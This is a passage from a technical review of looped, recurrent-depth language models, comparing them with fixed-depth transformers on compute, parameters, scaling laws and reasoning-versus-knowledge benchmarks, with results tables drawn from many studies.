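With one pass, the looped model is worse than its fixed-depth twin on all twelve benchmarks, though both do the same amount of arithmetic. It beats the twin on every benchmark with three or four passes. On GSM8K, the gain over the twin is 14 points. Measuring from the looped model's own single pass would give 23 points, which overstates the benefit of looping because that pass scores below the twin.

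With three passes, the looped model uses as much compute as the 3.9-billion-parameter model and scores within about a point of it on mathematics and reading, while storing 37 percent as many parameters. It falls further behind on tests of knowledge and common sense, by 9 points on HellaSwag. It also took 1.4 times as much compute to train as the larger model, because training always used four passes. Marchenko and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. In a separate run with eight passes, each of the last four passes changed the loss by about 0.01 nats or less.

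Training a looped model need not take more computation if the model starts small. In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) begin with a shallow model, deepen it by copying layers, and later use the computation this saved to loop a middle block. Their looped model matched a fixed-depth one in parameters, training tokens and training FLOPs. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 27.5 over 22 tasks, compared with 23.0 for the fixed-depth model. Each extra pass still adds computation when the model is used.

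### Converting an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive, so several teams have tried adding a loop to an existing model. Running its layers again tends not to work, because the first layers are trained to take input that resembles word embeddings, while the last layers produce states that are nearly ready to become a prediction. A second *UpLoop* paper, *UpLoop: Upcycling Large Language Models with Gated Loop* (2026), gives this mismatch as the reason to loop each layer on its own before moving to the next.

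Most conversions loop a block in the middle of the model and train the model to work with the loop. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of about a billion parameters in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. They kept 16 of TinyLlama's 22 layers: the first 4 as the opening block, 8 later ones as the looped block, and the last 4 as the closing block. They also added a linear layer for input injection. They gradually raised the average loop count during training, which saved computation and slightly improved the result.

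Starting from trained weights helped a lot. After 120 billion tokens of training, a model converted from layers of Llama-3.2-1B was still well ahead of one that started with random weights. The team extrapolated that the randomly initialized one would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

Removing layers damages a model, so McLeish and colleagues added a healing phase, training on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text before another 26 billion that included mathematics and instructions. Without healing, the converted TinyLlama scored 32.7 percent on ARC-Challenge with 32 passes, while the original model trained on the same data scored 35.2 percent. With healing, it scored 37.7 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for the original after the same two phases. On GSM8K, the healed model scored 26.5 percent with one pass and 51.2 percent with 32, while the original scored 45.2 percent.

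A fair measure of the gain on GSM8K is therefore 6 points rather than 25. The converted model achieved this with about a quarter fewer parameters, excluding embeddings, but its 32 passes required 264 layer computations per token instead of 22. It was trained with an average of four passes and, unlike Ouro, still worked well at 32. One difference from Ouro is that its loop count varied during training. In further experiments on mathematical text, McLeish and colleagues compared models at equal training FLOPs. The looped models did about as well as the originals on small budgets and kept improving after the originals had levelled off.

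In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) took OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, and repeated 4 of them without removing layers or adding parameters. They measured how much each layer changes the direction of the internal state, and chose 4 consecutive middle layers where the direction changes slowly and steadily. They then reran the last stage of the model's original training, on 50 billion tokens, once for each loop count.

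| Passes | Layer computations per token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 44.05 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 20 | 51.10 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 24 | 54.36 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 28 | 55.50 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 32 | 56.56 | 4.33 |

The single-pass model was trained with one pass, so it is a fair baseline. Each row is a separately trained model, so the table doesn't show what happens if a user adds passes after training. The GSM8K score rose by 12.5 points with twice the layer computations, and most of the gain came from the first two extra passes. The best model on MATH used three passes, but all the scores are so low that the differences mean little. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed.

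Marchenko and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B by looping all of its layers. Initially, predictions were slightly worse after the second and third passes than after the first. Input injection, with a single learned number setting the share of the original embeddings, was enough to make the later passes better. With two passes, the converted model scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 66.6 for the original after the same extra training. This was still well below the larger Qwen3-4B, which scored 82.9 after the same training and needs somewhat more arithmetic per token than the two-pass model.

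A looped model can also learn to carry out a step-by-step procedure. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) looped the middle 12 of 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained the model on chains such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve". Shapiro first graded the state after every pass, so that each pass would move one step along the chain. The model kept this stepwise method when later training graded only the final answer. On chains of 1 to 14 steps, it answered 84 percent correctly, compared with 28 percent for the same base model trained to answer directly and 37 percent for a direct-answer model three times the size. Training only 6 million added parameters, with the original weights frozen, worked as well overall as retraining the 180 million in the looped block and its connecting layers.

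The procedure worked on problems up to about 1.5 times as long as those in training. A model trained on up to 12 steps was still right 70 percent of the time at 18 steps, but only 11 percent at 22. Extra passes also carried the model past the correct answer. When Shapiro ran three-step problems for more than three passes, the state moved on to the next name in the chain 93 percent of the time. Extra passes also hurt performance on a set of ARC-Challenge questions, where an earlier version got 155 right with one pass, as many as the original model, but only 71 with eight. The model in this experiment had learned to solve one type of problem, and this ability transferred little even to the same task worded differently.

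All these conversions used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the benefit may not carry over to larger ones. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters that learned to loop during reasoning training. It compared each with an unlooped version trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Looping helped only the smallest model; the looped 4 and 9 billion parameter models did not beat their unlooped versions, even ignoring the compute used by the extra passes.

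## How many parameters is an extra pass worth?

The answer depends on which fixed-depth model the looped model is compared with. A fixed-depth model with the same number of parameters does less computation, while one that does the same amount of computation has more parameters.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a looped model with two fixed-depth models, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same effective depth. The looped model has 8 opening layers, 12 shared layers that run 8 times, and 8 closing layers, so it stores 28 layers (730 million parameters) but has an effective depth of 112. The first fixed-depth model has 28 layers and 730 million parameters, and the second has 112 layers and 2.9 billion parameters. The team trained all three on 336 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of their ten benchmarks,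 including TriviaQA, which consists of factual quiz questions.

| Benchmark | Fixed-depth, 730M | Looped, 730M | Fixed-depth, 2.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

On all ten benchmarks, the looped model beat the small fixed-depth model and lost to the large one. It closed 94 percent of the gap between them on GSM8K but only 25 percent on TriviaQA. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) points out that Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2020 scaling study, where models that shared weights did better at equal parameters and worse at equal compute.

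### An exchange rate between passes and parameters

Schwethelm and colleagues quantified this comparison by keeping the effective depth at 20 layers and varying how much of it came from repetition, which they call an iso-depth design. Every looped model had 2 opening layers, 2 closing layers and a shared block that supplied the other 16 layer computations. The block had 8 layers if it ran twice, 4 if it ran four times and 2 if it ran eight times. Models of equal width therefore do almost the same arithmetic per token and differ mainly in how many unique parameters they have. With 2, 4 and 8 passes, a looped model has 61, 41 and 31 percent as many unique parameters as a fixed-depth model of the same width.

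The team trained 116 models with loop counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8, at six compute budgets from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget they tried several widths, and the wider models trained on fewer tokens. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the validation loss and D is the number of training tokens. N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The middle term shrinks with more parameters, and the last term shrinks with more data. When r = 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law, a standard description of how the loss of fixed-depth models falls with size and data.

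The new part is φ, the recurrence-equivalence exponent. If φ were 1, r passes through a block would be worth r separate blocks, and looping would carry no penalty at equal compute. If φ were 0, extra passes would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53, and fixing φ at 0 or 1 gave a clearly worse fit. Adding models with effective depths of 18 and 24, for 240 models in all, gave an estimate of 0.47.

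Because φ is below 1, looped models have higher loss than fixed-depth models at equal compute. The table shows the difference, using the best width at each budget.

| Passes | Extra loss across the six budgets (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

Repeated runs at the largest budget varied by 0.001 to 0.003 nats, so chance does not explain these gaps. A gap of 0.06 nats means that the looped model typically gives the correct token about 6 percent less probability. The fitted law implies that at the largest budget, a fixed-depth model could match the four-pass model with roughly 40 percent less training compute.

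The team trained one more pair of models, with about 20 times the largest previous budget, to check whether the gap closes with scale. The fixed-depth model had 1.14 billion parameters, and the four-pass model of the same width had 464 million. After each had trained on 47 billion tokens, the gap was 0.061 nats, within the range for four-pass models at the smaller budgets.

### A worked example

A fixed-depth model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. A four-pass model of the same width and effective depth stores 2 opening, 4 shared and 2 closing layers. The opening and closing layers hold 200 million parameters, and the shared block holds 208 million, including 8 million in a small layer that handles input injection, for a total of about 410 million.

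Four passes multiply the value of the shared block by 4^0.46, or about 1.89. The looped model's effective number of parameters is therefore

200 million + 1.89 × 208 million ≈ 594 million.

Schwethelm and colleagues give 580 million because they leave out the injection layer here, although they include it in their figure of 410 million. By either count, the looped model predicts text about as well as a fixed-depth model with just under 600 million parameters trained on the same data, but it takes as much compute to train as a model with 1 billion parameters.

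By the same arithmetic, a second pass adds the equivalent of 78 million parameters, a third adds 59 million, and a fourth adds 49 million. Each added pass takes as much computation as 208 million new parameters would.

### Better loops and worse ones

The exponent φ depends on how the loop works and how the model is trained. Schwethelm and colleagues changed one thing at a time and repeated the experiment at their four smallest budgets, where the original design had a φ of 0.45.

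Their first change was truncated backpropagation, which Huginn also used. They kept gradients only from the last half of the passes, which saved about 30 percent of the training compute per token, and used the savings to train on more tokens. This lowered the loss at a given compute budget, but φ also fell, to 0.38, so each pass was worth less. The lower loss came from the extra data and from wider models, which take more compute to run. The team attributes the fall in φ to the early passes no longer receiving an accurate training signal.

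Hyperconnections had the opposite effect on φ, raising it to 0.65, and they also lowered the loss. They give the looped model several parallel internal states instead of one; this experiment used two. Before each pass, the model blends the two states into one input. Afterwards, it mixes the states and adds the block's output to each. The proportions are all learned, which takes only 32 parameters in a four-pass model. Information from earlier passes can therefore bypass the shared block. At some budgets, two-pass models matched or beat fixed-depth models.

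Schwethelm and colleagues did not give the fixed-depth models hyperconnections, although those models can use them too. Part of the rise in φ may therefore come from comparing against a weaker baseline, though the team expects this effect to be modest.

All these values of φ come from small models and from average loss on educational web text. The team also fitted φ to groups of benchmarks and got higher values for factual knowledge and reading, but their reasoning results were too noisy for an estimate. The formula also implies that enough passes could replace any number of parameters, because r^φ keeps growing with r. This limitation matters more for large loop counts.

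### A ceiling on the gain

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replaced the power of r with an expression that levels off. In their law, the effective number of parameters is

N + κ₁ N_rec (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂)).

N is the number of parameters in the model, κ₁ sets the most that looping can add, as a multiple of the shared block, and κ₂ sets how quickly the gain approaches that ceiling. The researchers fitted a power law and the law with a ceiling to models with up to 8 passes, then used each to predict the loss of models with 16. The power law predicted losses that were too low, with a typical error of 0.031 nats, compared with 0.009 nats for the law with a ceiling.

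In the final fit, κ₁ is 0.37 for ordinary models, so no number of extra passes would add more than 37 percent of one new block. The table shows how many separate blocks a repeated block is worth under this fit and under each φ.

| Estimate | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for sharing (φ = 1) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Hyperconnections (φ = 0.65) | 1.57 | 2.46 | 3.86 |
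| Standard loop (φ = 0.46) | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.60 |
| Truncated backpropagation (φ = 0.38) | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.20 |
| Law with a ceiling (κ₁ = 0.37) | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

The two teams' estimates are far apart even at two passes, where a ceiling should hardly matter. One possible reason is block size. Chen and colleagues looped blocks of 16 to 28 layers, compared with 2 to 8 in the iso-depth experiments, and a deeper block may gain less from another pass. They also trained on far more data, between 100 and 500 billion tokens per model. Neither team tested which difference matters.

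The ceiling is higher for mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few. These models can therefore store many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. When a model stores eight experts for each one that a token uses, the fitted ceiling rises from 0.37 to roughly 0.7 of a block. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the router, which can pick different experts on each pass. It often picks the same ones, though. At this ratio, tokens that made two passes used only 1.21 times as many different experts as tokens that made one.

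### Paying for passes with training data

At a fixed budget, extra passes have to replace something else, and in the iso-depth experiments they replaced parameters. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the number of parameters fixed and examined whether extra training compute should go into more passes or more data.

First they had to make looped models train reliably. They wrote each pass as

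next state = A × state + B × input + the contribution of the transformer layers.

A determines how much of the old state carries over. If it enlarges the state by 10 percent per pass, the carried-over part is 21 times as large after 32 passes. Earlier designs allowed this, and the runs that failed were those in which A had grown too large. Parcae, the team's model, restricts A so that the carried-over part always shrinks. It trained successfully at all five learning rates the team tried, while a standard looped model succeeded only at the lowest.

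Prairie and colleagues then trained models with 140 and 370 million parameters at several compute budgets. They found that passes and data should grow together. With ten times the compute, the best average number of passes was about 2.5 times as high and the best number of tokens about 6 times as high. The next table compares these models' scores on Core, a suite of 22 language tasks, with those of single-pass models that had the same size and budget but trained on more data.

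| Parameters | Training FLOPs (× 10¹⁸) | Best average loop count | Core score, looped | Core score, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140M | 4 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140M | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140M | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

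The single-pass models usually performed better at small budgets and the looped models at large ones. This makes sense, because more data helps a small model less and less. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter and token, the 140-million-parameter single-pass model with the largest budget had seen around 500 tokens per parameter, while the optimum under the Chinchilla law is about 20. With that much compute, developers would normally train a larger model, which the experiment did not include. The results therefore apply when developers cannot store more parameters, for example on a phone.

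*Parcae* says in its abstract that its model achieves up to 87.5 percent of the quality of a transformer twice its size. That percentage measures how much of the score gap between a smaller and a larger fixed-depth model the looped model closed. On Core, a fixed-depth model with 770 million parameters scored 22.4 and one with 1.3 billion scored 25.5, while a looped model with 770 million scored 25.1. The looped model ran the middle third of its layers eight times, which takes about 3.3 times as many layer computations as running every layer once, so it did more arithmetic per token than the larger model.

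Chen and colleagues did compare a looped model with a larger single-pass model, in a much bigger experiment with mixture-of-experts models. The looped model stored 1.3 billion parameters and used 0.3 billion of them for each token. The single-pass model was about twice as large on both counts. Each was trained with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, which covered 3 trillion tokens for the looped model and 6 trillion for the larger one. With four passes, the looped model averaged 36.5 percent on two reasoning benchmarks, compared with 36.4 percent for the larger model. But over all 14 benchmarks it averaged 46.7 percent, compared with 50.2, and it needed 1.5 times as much compute per token to run. So even with a fixed training budget, looping made up for having half the parameters only on reasoning.

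### Giving the parameters back

In the iso-depth comparison, the looped model always stores fewer parameters than the unlooped one, so its higher loss could come from the missing parameters rather than from the repetition itself. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, tests this by restoring the missing parameters. It uses mixture-of-experts models because extra experts add parameters but hardly any arithmetic.

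One of their comparisons shows how this works. The ordinary model has 12 layers with a width of 1,280. The looped model also has 12 layers, but the middle 6 run twice, for an effective depth of 18. The arithmetic in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the looped model can afford its second pass if it is narrower:

12 × 1,280² ≈ 19.7 million

18 × 1,056² ≈ 20.1 million

A width of 1,056 keeps the compute almost equal but makes every expert smaller, so the team increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. The two models then differed by 3 percent in compute per token and by less than half a percent in total parameters. The team also adjusted the attention layers to keep the KV cache sizes within 4 percent of each other.

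Under these conditions, the looped model had the lower loss in all 16 pairs the team compared, which included models with up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, looping saved between 7 and 10 percent of the training compute needed to reach a given loss. At 10²¹ FLOPs it saved between 15 and 18 percent, though the 95 percent intervals run from 8 to 28 percent. The savings depended on how many of its parameters the model used for each token. The team projects larger savings at 10²² FLOPs, but most of the intervals there include zero.

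Using more than two passes did not lower the loss further. In one of the smaller models, the loss was 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two passes, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Each extra pass forced the model to be narrower, and after the second, the narrowing raised the loss more than the extra pass lowered it. The researchers trained each version once, so the difference between three and four passes means little.

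Two other mixture-of-experts studies that *SMELT* discusses support the idea that looped models do worse because they store fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues matched compute but let the number of stored parameters fall, and their looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones. LoopMoE matched both compute and stored parameters, and its looped model beat the ordinary one on 8 of 9 benchmarks at 3 billion parameters and on all 9 at 9 billion.

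### Competing with fewer parameters

Some looped designs reportedly perform about as well as ordinary transformers at equal compute, despite storing fewer parameters. Hegazy and colleagues added a gate to the loop. After each pass, the gate sets how much of the old value to keep and how much to take from the block's output, separately for each number in the internal state. Their models store 36 to 37 percent as many parameters as the ordinary transformers they were compared with. At the smallest of three sizes, the gated model's loss averaged 3.145 over three runs, compared with 3.188 for the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model's results varied a lot between runs, and its best run reached 3.154.

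At the two larger sizes, the gated model's loss was 0.05 and 0.06 nats higher than the ordinary model's, about the same gap as for the four-pass models of Schwethelm and colleagues. These runs used only 9.8 billion tokens. When the team doubled the data, the gated model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the middle size.

Huang and colleagues also built a looped mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion stored parameters. They compared it with a 112-layer model that had four times as many stored parameters and used the same compute for training and generating text. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K and DROP and about the same on MATH500, and the team describes its other scores only as competitive. GSM8K and DROP both involve working through several steps, and a design can score higher on such tasks while a larger model still predicts ordinary text better.

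Whether looping is worthwhile for a given amount of training compute can also depend on memory. Chen and colleagues used their law to choose the best mixture-of-experts model for 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training. With 3 gigabytes for the weights, the law predicted that a model making two passes would be best. With 10 gigabytes, the predicted best was a larger model with more experts and a single pass. In *SMELT*, the looped model did better even though the ordinary model had just as much memory. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues chose among models of five fixed shapes, so they could not trade a little width for a second pass.

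## Which tasks gain from extra passes?

In most comparisons so far, looped models came closest to larger fixed-depth models on mathematics and fell furthest behind on factual questions. The usual explanation is that extra passes help a model reason but don't help it store knowledge. The evidence about storage is strong, but the evidence that extra passes improve reasoning is less consistent in language models than on artificial tasks, where it is clear.

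### Why another pass adds no facts

To answer a factual question without a source in the prompt, a model must have the fact in its weights. Much of this storage seems to be in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately after attention has gathered information from other tokens. This part works somewhat like a lookup table, in which some weights respond to a pattern, such as a person's name, and others add related information to the internal state. A second pass uses the same weights, so it gives the model another chance to retrieve a fact but doesn't increase how many facts it can store.

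*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier experiments that put the capacity of language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses this link to estimate the size of models from the facts they know. Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, tested whether looping changes this capacity. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, showing each biography 1,000 times. Because they had drawn every detail at random, they could calculate how much information there was to learn. Each person's birth date, university, employer and other attributes amount to about 47.6 bits. They then used the probabilities that a model gave to the correct attributes to work out how many of those bits it had stored.

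Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they made one pass or four. At that rate, one person's attributes take up about 24 parameters, so a model with a million parameters can hold the attributes of roughly 42,000 people, however many passes it makes.

### Using what is stored

The same team then tested looped models on a task that needs little knowledge but many steps. The model reads an expression such as (a × b) + (c − d) and must give the result modulo 23 without writing out any steps. It has to memorize the arithmetic tables for 23 numbers and apply them in the right order. The table shows percent accuracy on expressions of three lengths. The first four models do the same number of layer computations.

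| Layers stored | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

On the longest expressions, three layers run four times did far better than 12 separate layers. Since a 12-layer model could represent the same solution, the difference must come from what each model learned in a fixed number of training steps. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar result for Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Every looped model used 24 layer computations, and accuracy rose as the number of passes went from two to four to six.

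Zhu and colleagues also trained models on questions that combine three invented facts, such as who taught the mentor of someone's instructor. A six-layer model needed fewer training examples when it made more passes, which agrees with Kohli and colleagues' experiments on combining stored facts. The comparison at equal compute is less certain, because a 24-layer model sometimes did no better than a six-layer one, and the team suspects this was due to chance or poor tuning.

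### Language models at equal compute

Saunshi and colleagues looked for the same contrast in language models trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection that includes code and mathematics. They compared a 24-layer baseline of about a billion parameters with models that stored fewer layers and repeated them to reach the same effective depth.

The tests fall into four groups. Closed-book questions depend on memorized facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The third group is maths word problems. The fourth, which the team calls reasoning primitives, contains generated puzzles such as tracking the value of a variable. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

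| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, one pass | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, one pass | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, two passes | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, only the middle looped | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 layers, one pass | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, six passes | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

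Running all 12 layers twice closed 37 percent of the gap to the 24-layer model on closed-book questions and 56 percent on open-book ones. On maths problems and primitives, the looped model beat the 24-layer model, even though it predicted ordinary text less well. At points in training where looped and unlooped models predicted text equally well, they did about equally well on closed-book questions, but the looped models did better on open-book questions, maths problems and primitives.

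Every looped model led on primitives, but not all of them led on maths. The 24-layer model scored only 2.6 points higher on maths than the 12-layer one, leaving little gap to close, and the looped models that stored 4 or 8 layers scored below the 24-layer model. The model that looped only its middle layers doesn't fit the pattern either. It used as many parameters and as much compute as the model that repeated all 12 layers, but it almost matched the 24-layer model on memorized facts and fell slightly behind it on maths.

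Another experiment suggests that the gain in reasoning comes from making layers similar, and the loss of knowledge from removing parameters. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with all its parameters, but added a term to the training loss that rewarded successive four-layer blocks for having similar weights. The model predicted text as well as the baseline and scored higher on closed-book questions (12.5 percent), maths (36.4) and primitives (57.2). The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a weaker version of the same term lowered the score on primitives to 42.5.

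### Differences between school subjects

Ouro's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, show that reasoning is hard to separate from knowledge in practice. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven subjects.

| Subject | 1 pass | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 31.0 | 79.1 |
| Formal logic | 23.8 | 57.9 |
| High school geography | 44.4 | 81.8 |
| High school government and politics | 39.4 | 79.8 |
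| Abstract algebra | 27.0 | 36.0 |
| Virology | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Global facts | 36.0 | 39.0 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasize the large gains in mathematics and logic and the small ones in virology and global facts. But geography and government, which also depend heavily on facts, gained about 40 points, while abstract algebra gained only 9. Part of the explanation is that the single-pass baseline is weak. After one pass, the model may not yet be able to use a fact stored in its weights. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) points out that the storage experiments measured only the output after the last pass, and examines when facts become readable over the course of the passes.

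The fixed-depth twin that Marchenko and colleagues trained is a better baseline. Their looped model beat it by 17 points on a test of finding the input that makes a program produce a given output, and by about 10 points on both MMLU and competition mathematics. So looping can improve a model's scores on knowledge tests without adding parameters or storage capacity.

### What Huginn uses its passes for

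The number of passes that Huginn benefits from depends on both the task and the prompt. Geiping and colleagues report that its HellaSwag score nearly levels off at 8 passes, while its scores on school maths problems and programming continue to rise. On ARC-Challenge, the useful number of passes rose from about 10 to about 32 when the prompt included many worked examples. The questions require the same stored facts in both cases, so recall alone can't explain the difference.

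The team also let Huginn stop as soon as another pass hardly changed its prediction. On average, it took 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. The number of passes before a prediction settles is therefore not a good measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

The comparison with Huginn's single-pass twin doesn't show a clean split between reasoning and recall either. After 180 billion training tokens, looping had raised accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, from 73.2 to 80.6 percent, but on the harder ARC-Challenge only from 27.0 to 29.2. Geiping and colleagues write that looping helped more on hard questions such as ARC-Challenge than on SciQ, but these scores show the opposite. The fivefold gain on maths word problems better supports their view.

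They also ran an open-book test on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that each depend on a particular fact. Huginn answered 38.2 percent correctly with only the question in the prompt, and 49.2 percent when the prompt also included the relevant fact. They took this as a sign that the model can reason about facts but has memorized fewer of them.

| Model | Question only | With the relevant fact | Gain |
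|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 passes | 38.2 | 49.2 | 11.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 35.4 | 48.0 | 12.6 |
| OLMo-7B, July 2024 version | 41.6 | 53.2 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.2 | 53.4 | 7.2 |

The two fixed-depth models in the middle rows gained slightly more than Huginn. The test shows that Huginn lacked some of the facts it needed, but not that looping made it better at using them. A more direct test would measure whether supplying the facts helps more as the number of passes increases.

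### Adding memory to a looped model

If looped models mainly lack storage, adding more should help. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a 12-layer model trained on 14 billion tokens. Each layer repeats, up to a set limit, before the next one starts, and a learned halting rule determines how much each repetition contributes to the layer's output.

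The added memory consists of slots, each with a learned key and value. Every layer has 1,024 slots of its own, and all layers share another 512. A layer compares its current state with the keys and retrieves an average of the values, weighted toward better matches. A learned gate then sets how much of the result to add to the state. Unlike a KV cache, these slots change only during training. They add about 10 million parameters.

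The table compares the models on maths problems and on eight tests of everyday knowledge and language understanding. The maths column gives the number of bits per byte needed to encode the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Maths, bits per byte | Everyday knowledge, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass | 200M | 2.163 | 47.7 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes each | 200M | 1.687 | 50.1 |
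| 12 layers, up to 7 passes each | 200M | 1.659 | 49.8 |
| 36 layers, one pass | 332M | 1.801 | 52.3 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes each, with memory | 210M | 1.616 | 51.1 |

The 12-layer model with three passes uses about as much compute as the 36-layer model, but it needed 6.4 percent fewer bits on maths. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes this as performing 6.4 percent better, which refers to bits rather than the number of problems solved. The team measured bits because accuracy on maths problems can stay near zero throughout training in models this small.

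Looping raised accuracy on everyday knowledge by only 2.4 points, though that is about half the gap to the 36-layer model. Allowing more than three passes brought no clear further gain. The memory added another point, but only when training began with the gates almost fully open. When they began half open or nearly closed, accuracy was 48.1 and 47.2 percent respectively, lower than without the memory. All the accuracies for individual tests are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each test had only 128 questions. If so, chance could account for differences of this size.

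Frey and colleagues suggest that looping improves how attention moves information, while feed-forward layers still limit how much the model knows. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives this idea some support. It repeats only the part of the network that mixes information between tokens, not the main feed-forward computation, and finds that the benefits of looping remain.

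### Evidence against a simple split

Schwethelm and colleagues tested the contrast with 18 tasks in four groups much like those of Saunshi and colleagues. They measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and fitted a separate φ, the exponent for how much capacity repetition adds, to each group. The last column shows how much higher the loss was with four passes than with separate layers in their largest pair of models, which had equal effective depth.

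| Type of text or task | φ, with 95 percent interval | Extra loss with four passes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.46 (0.41 to 0.53) | 0.061 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.58 (0.50 to 0.70) | 0.081 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.85) | 0.050 |
| Maths word problems | too noisy to fit | 0.028 |
| Reasoning primitives | too noisy to fit | −0.005 |

Extra passes appear to help with factual questions. The estimate of φ for knowledge is higher than for ordinary text, although the two intervals overlap, and it would be close to zero if extra passes did nothing. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier worked example, the four-pass model that was worth 580 million parameters on ordinary text would be worth about 650 million on factual knowledge and 735 million on reading. Hyperconnections, which let information bypass the shared block, raised φ to 0.80 for knowledge and 0.94 for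 reading.

The looped models still did worse on knowledge than fixed-depth models with the same compute, at every budget. The gap in the last column is also larger for knowledge than for any other group, even though φ is higher for knowledge than for ordinary text. The two measures can differ because φ only converts passes into an equivalent number of parameters, while the gap in loss also depends on how much each added parameter helps on the task. Added parameters may help more than average on factual recall.

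Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and fixed-depth models on maths problems and primitives. They trained the best model of each type three times at the largest budget of their main experiment, and the two types differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. In a larger pair of models, the gaps between the two types were smallest on these tasks, as the reasoning hypothesis predicts, but this result comes from a single run of each model.

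### What would reconcile the results

The findings on knowledge are compatible if storing a fact and learning to retrieve it are separate problems. Zhu and colleagues showed their models each biography 1,000 times, which was ample exposure to fill their capacity. Ordinary text mentions many facts only a few times, so a small model may fail to learn or retrieve them long before it reaches its capacity. Extra passes could help it learn or retrieve those facts without raising the limit of about 2 bits per parameter.

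The two teams may disagree about reasoning because they used different training data and measured performance differently. Saunshi and colleagues reported accuracy for models trained on 250 billion tokens from a broad mixture. Schwethelm and colleagues reported loss for models trained on educational web text, with 47 billion tokens for the largest pair and far fewer for the rest. They suggest that training on more reasoning-heavy text might reveal differences that their experiment could not detect.

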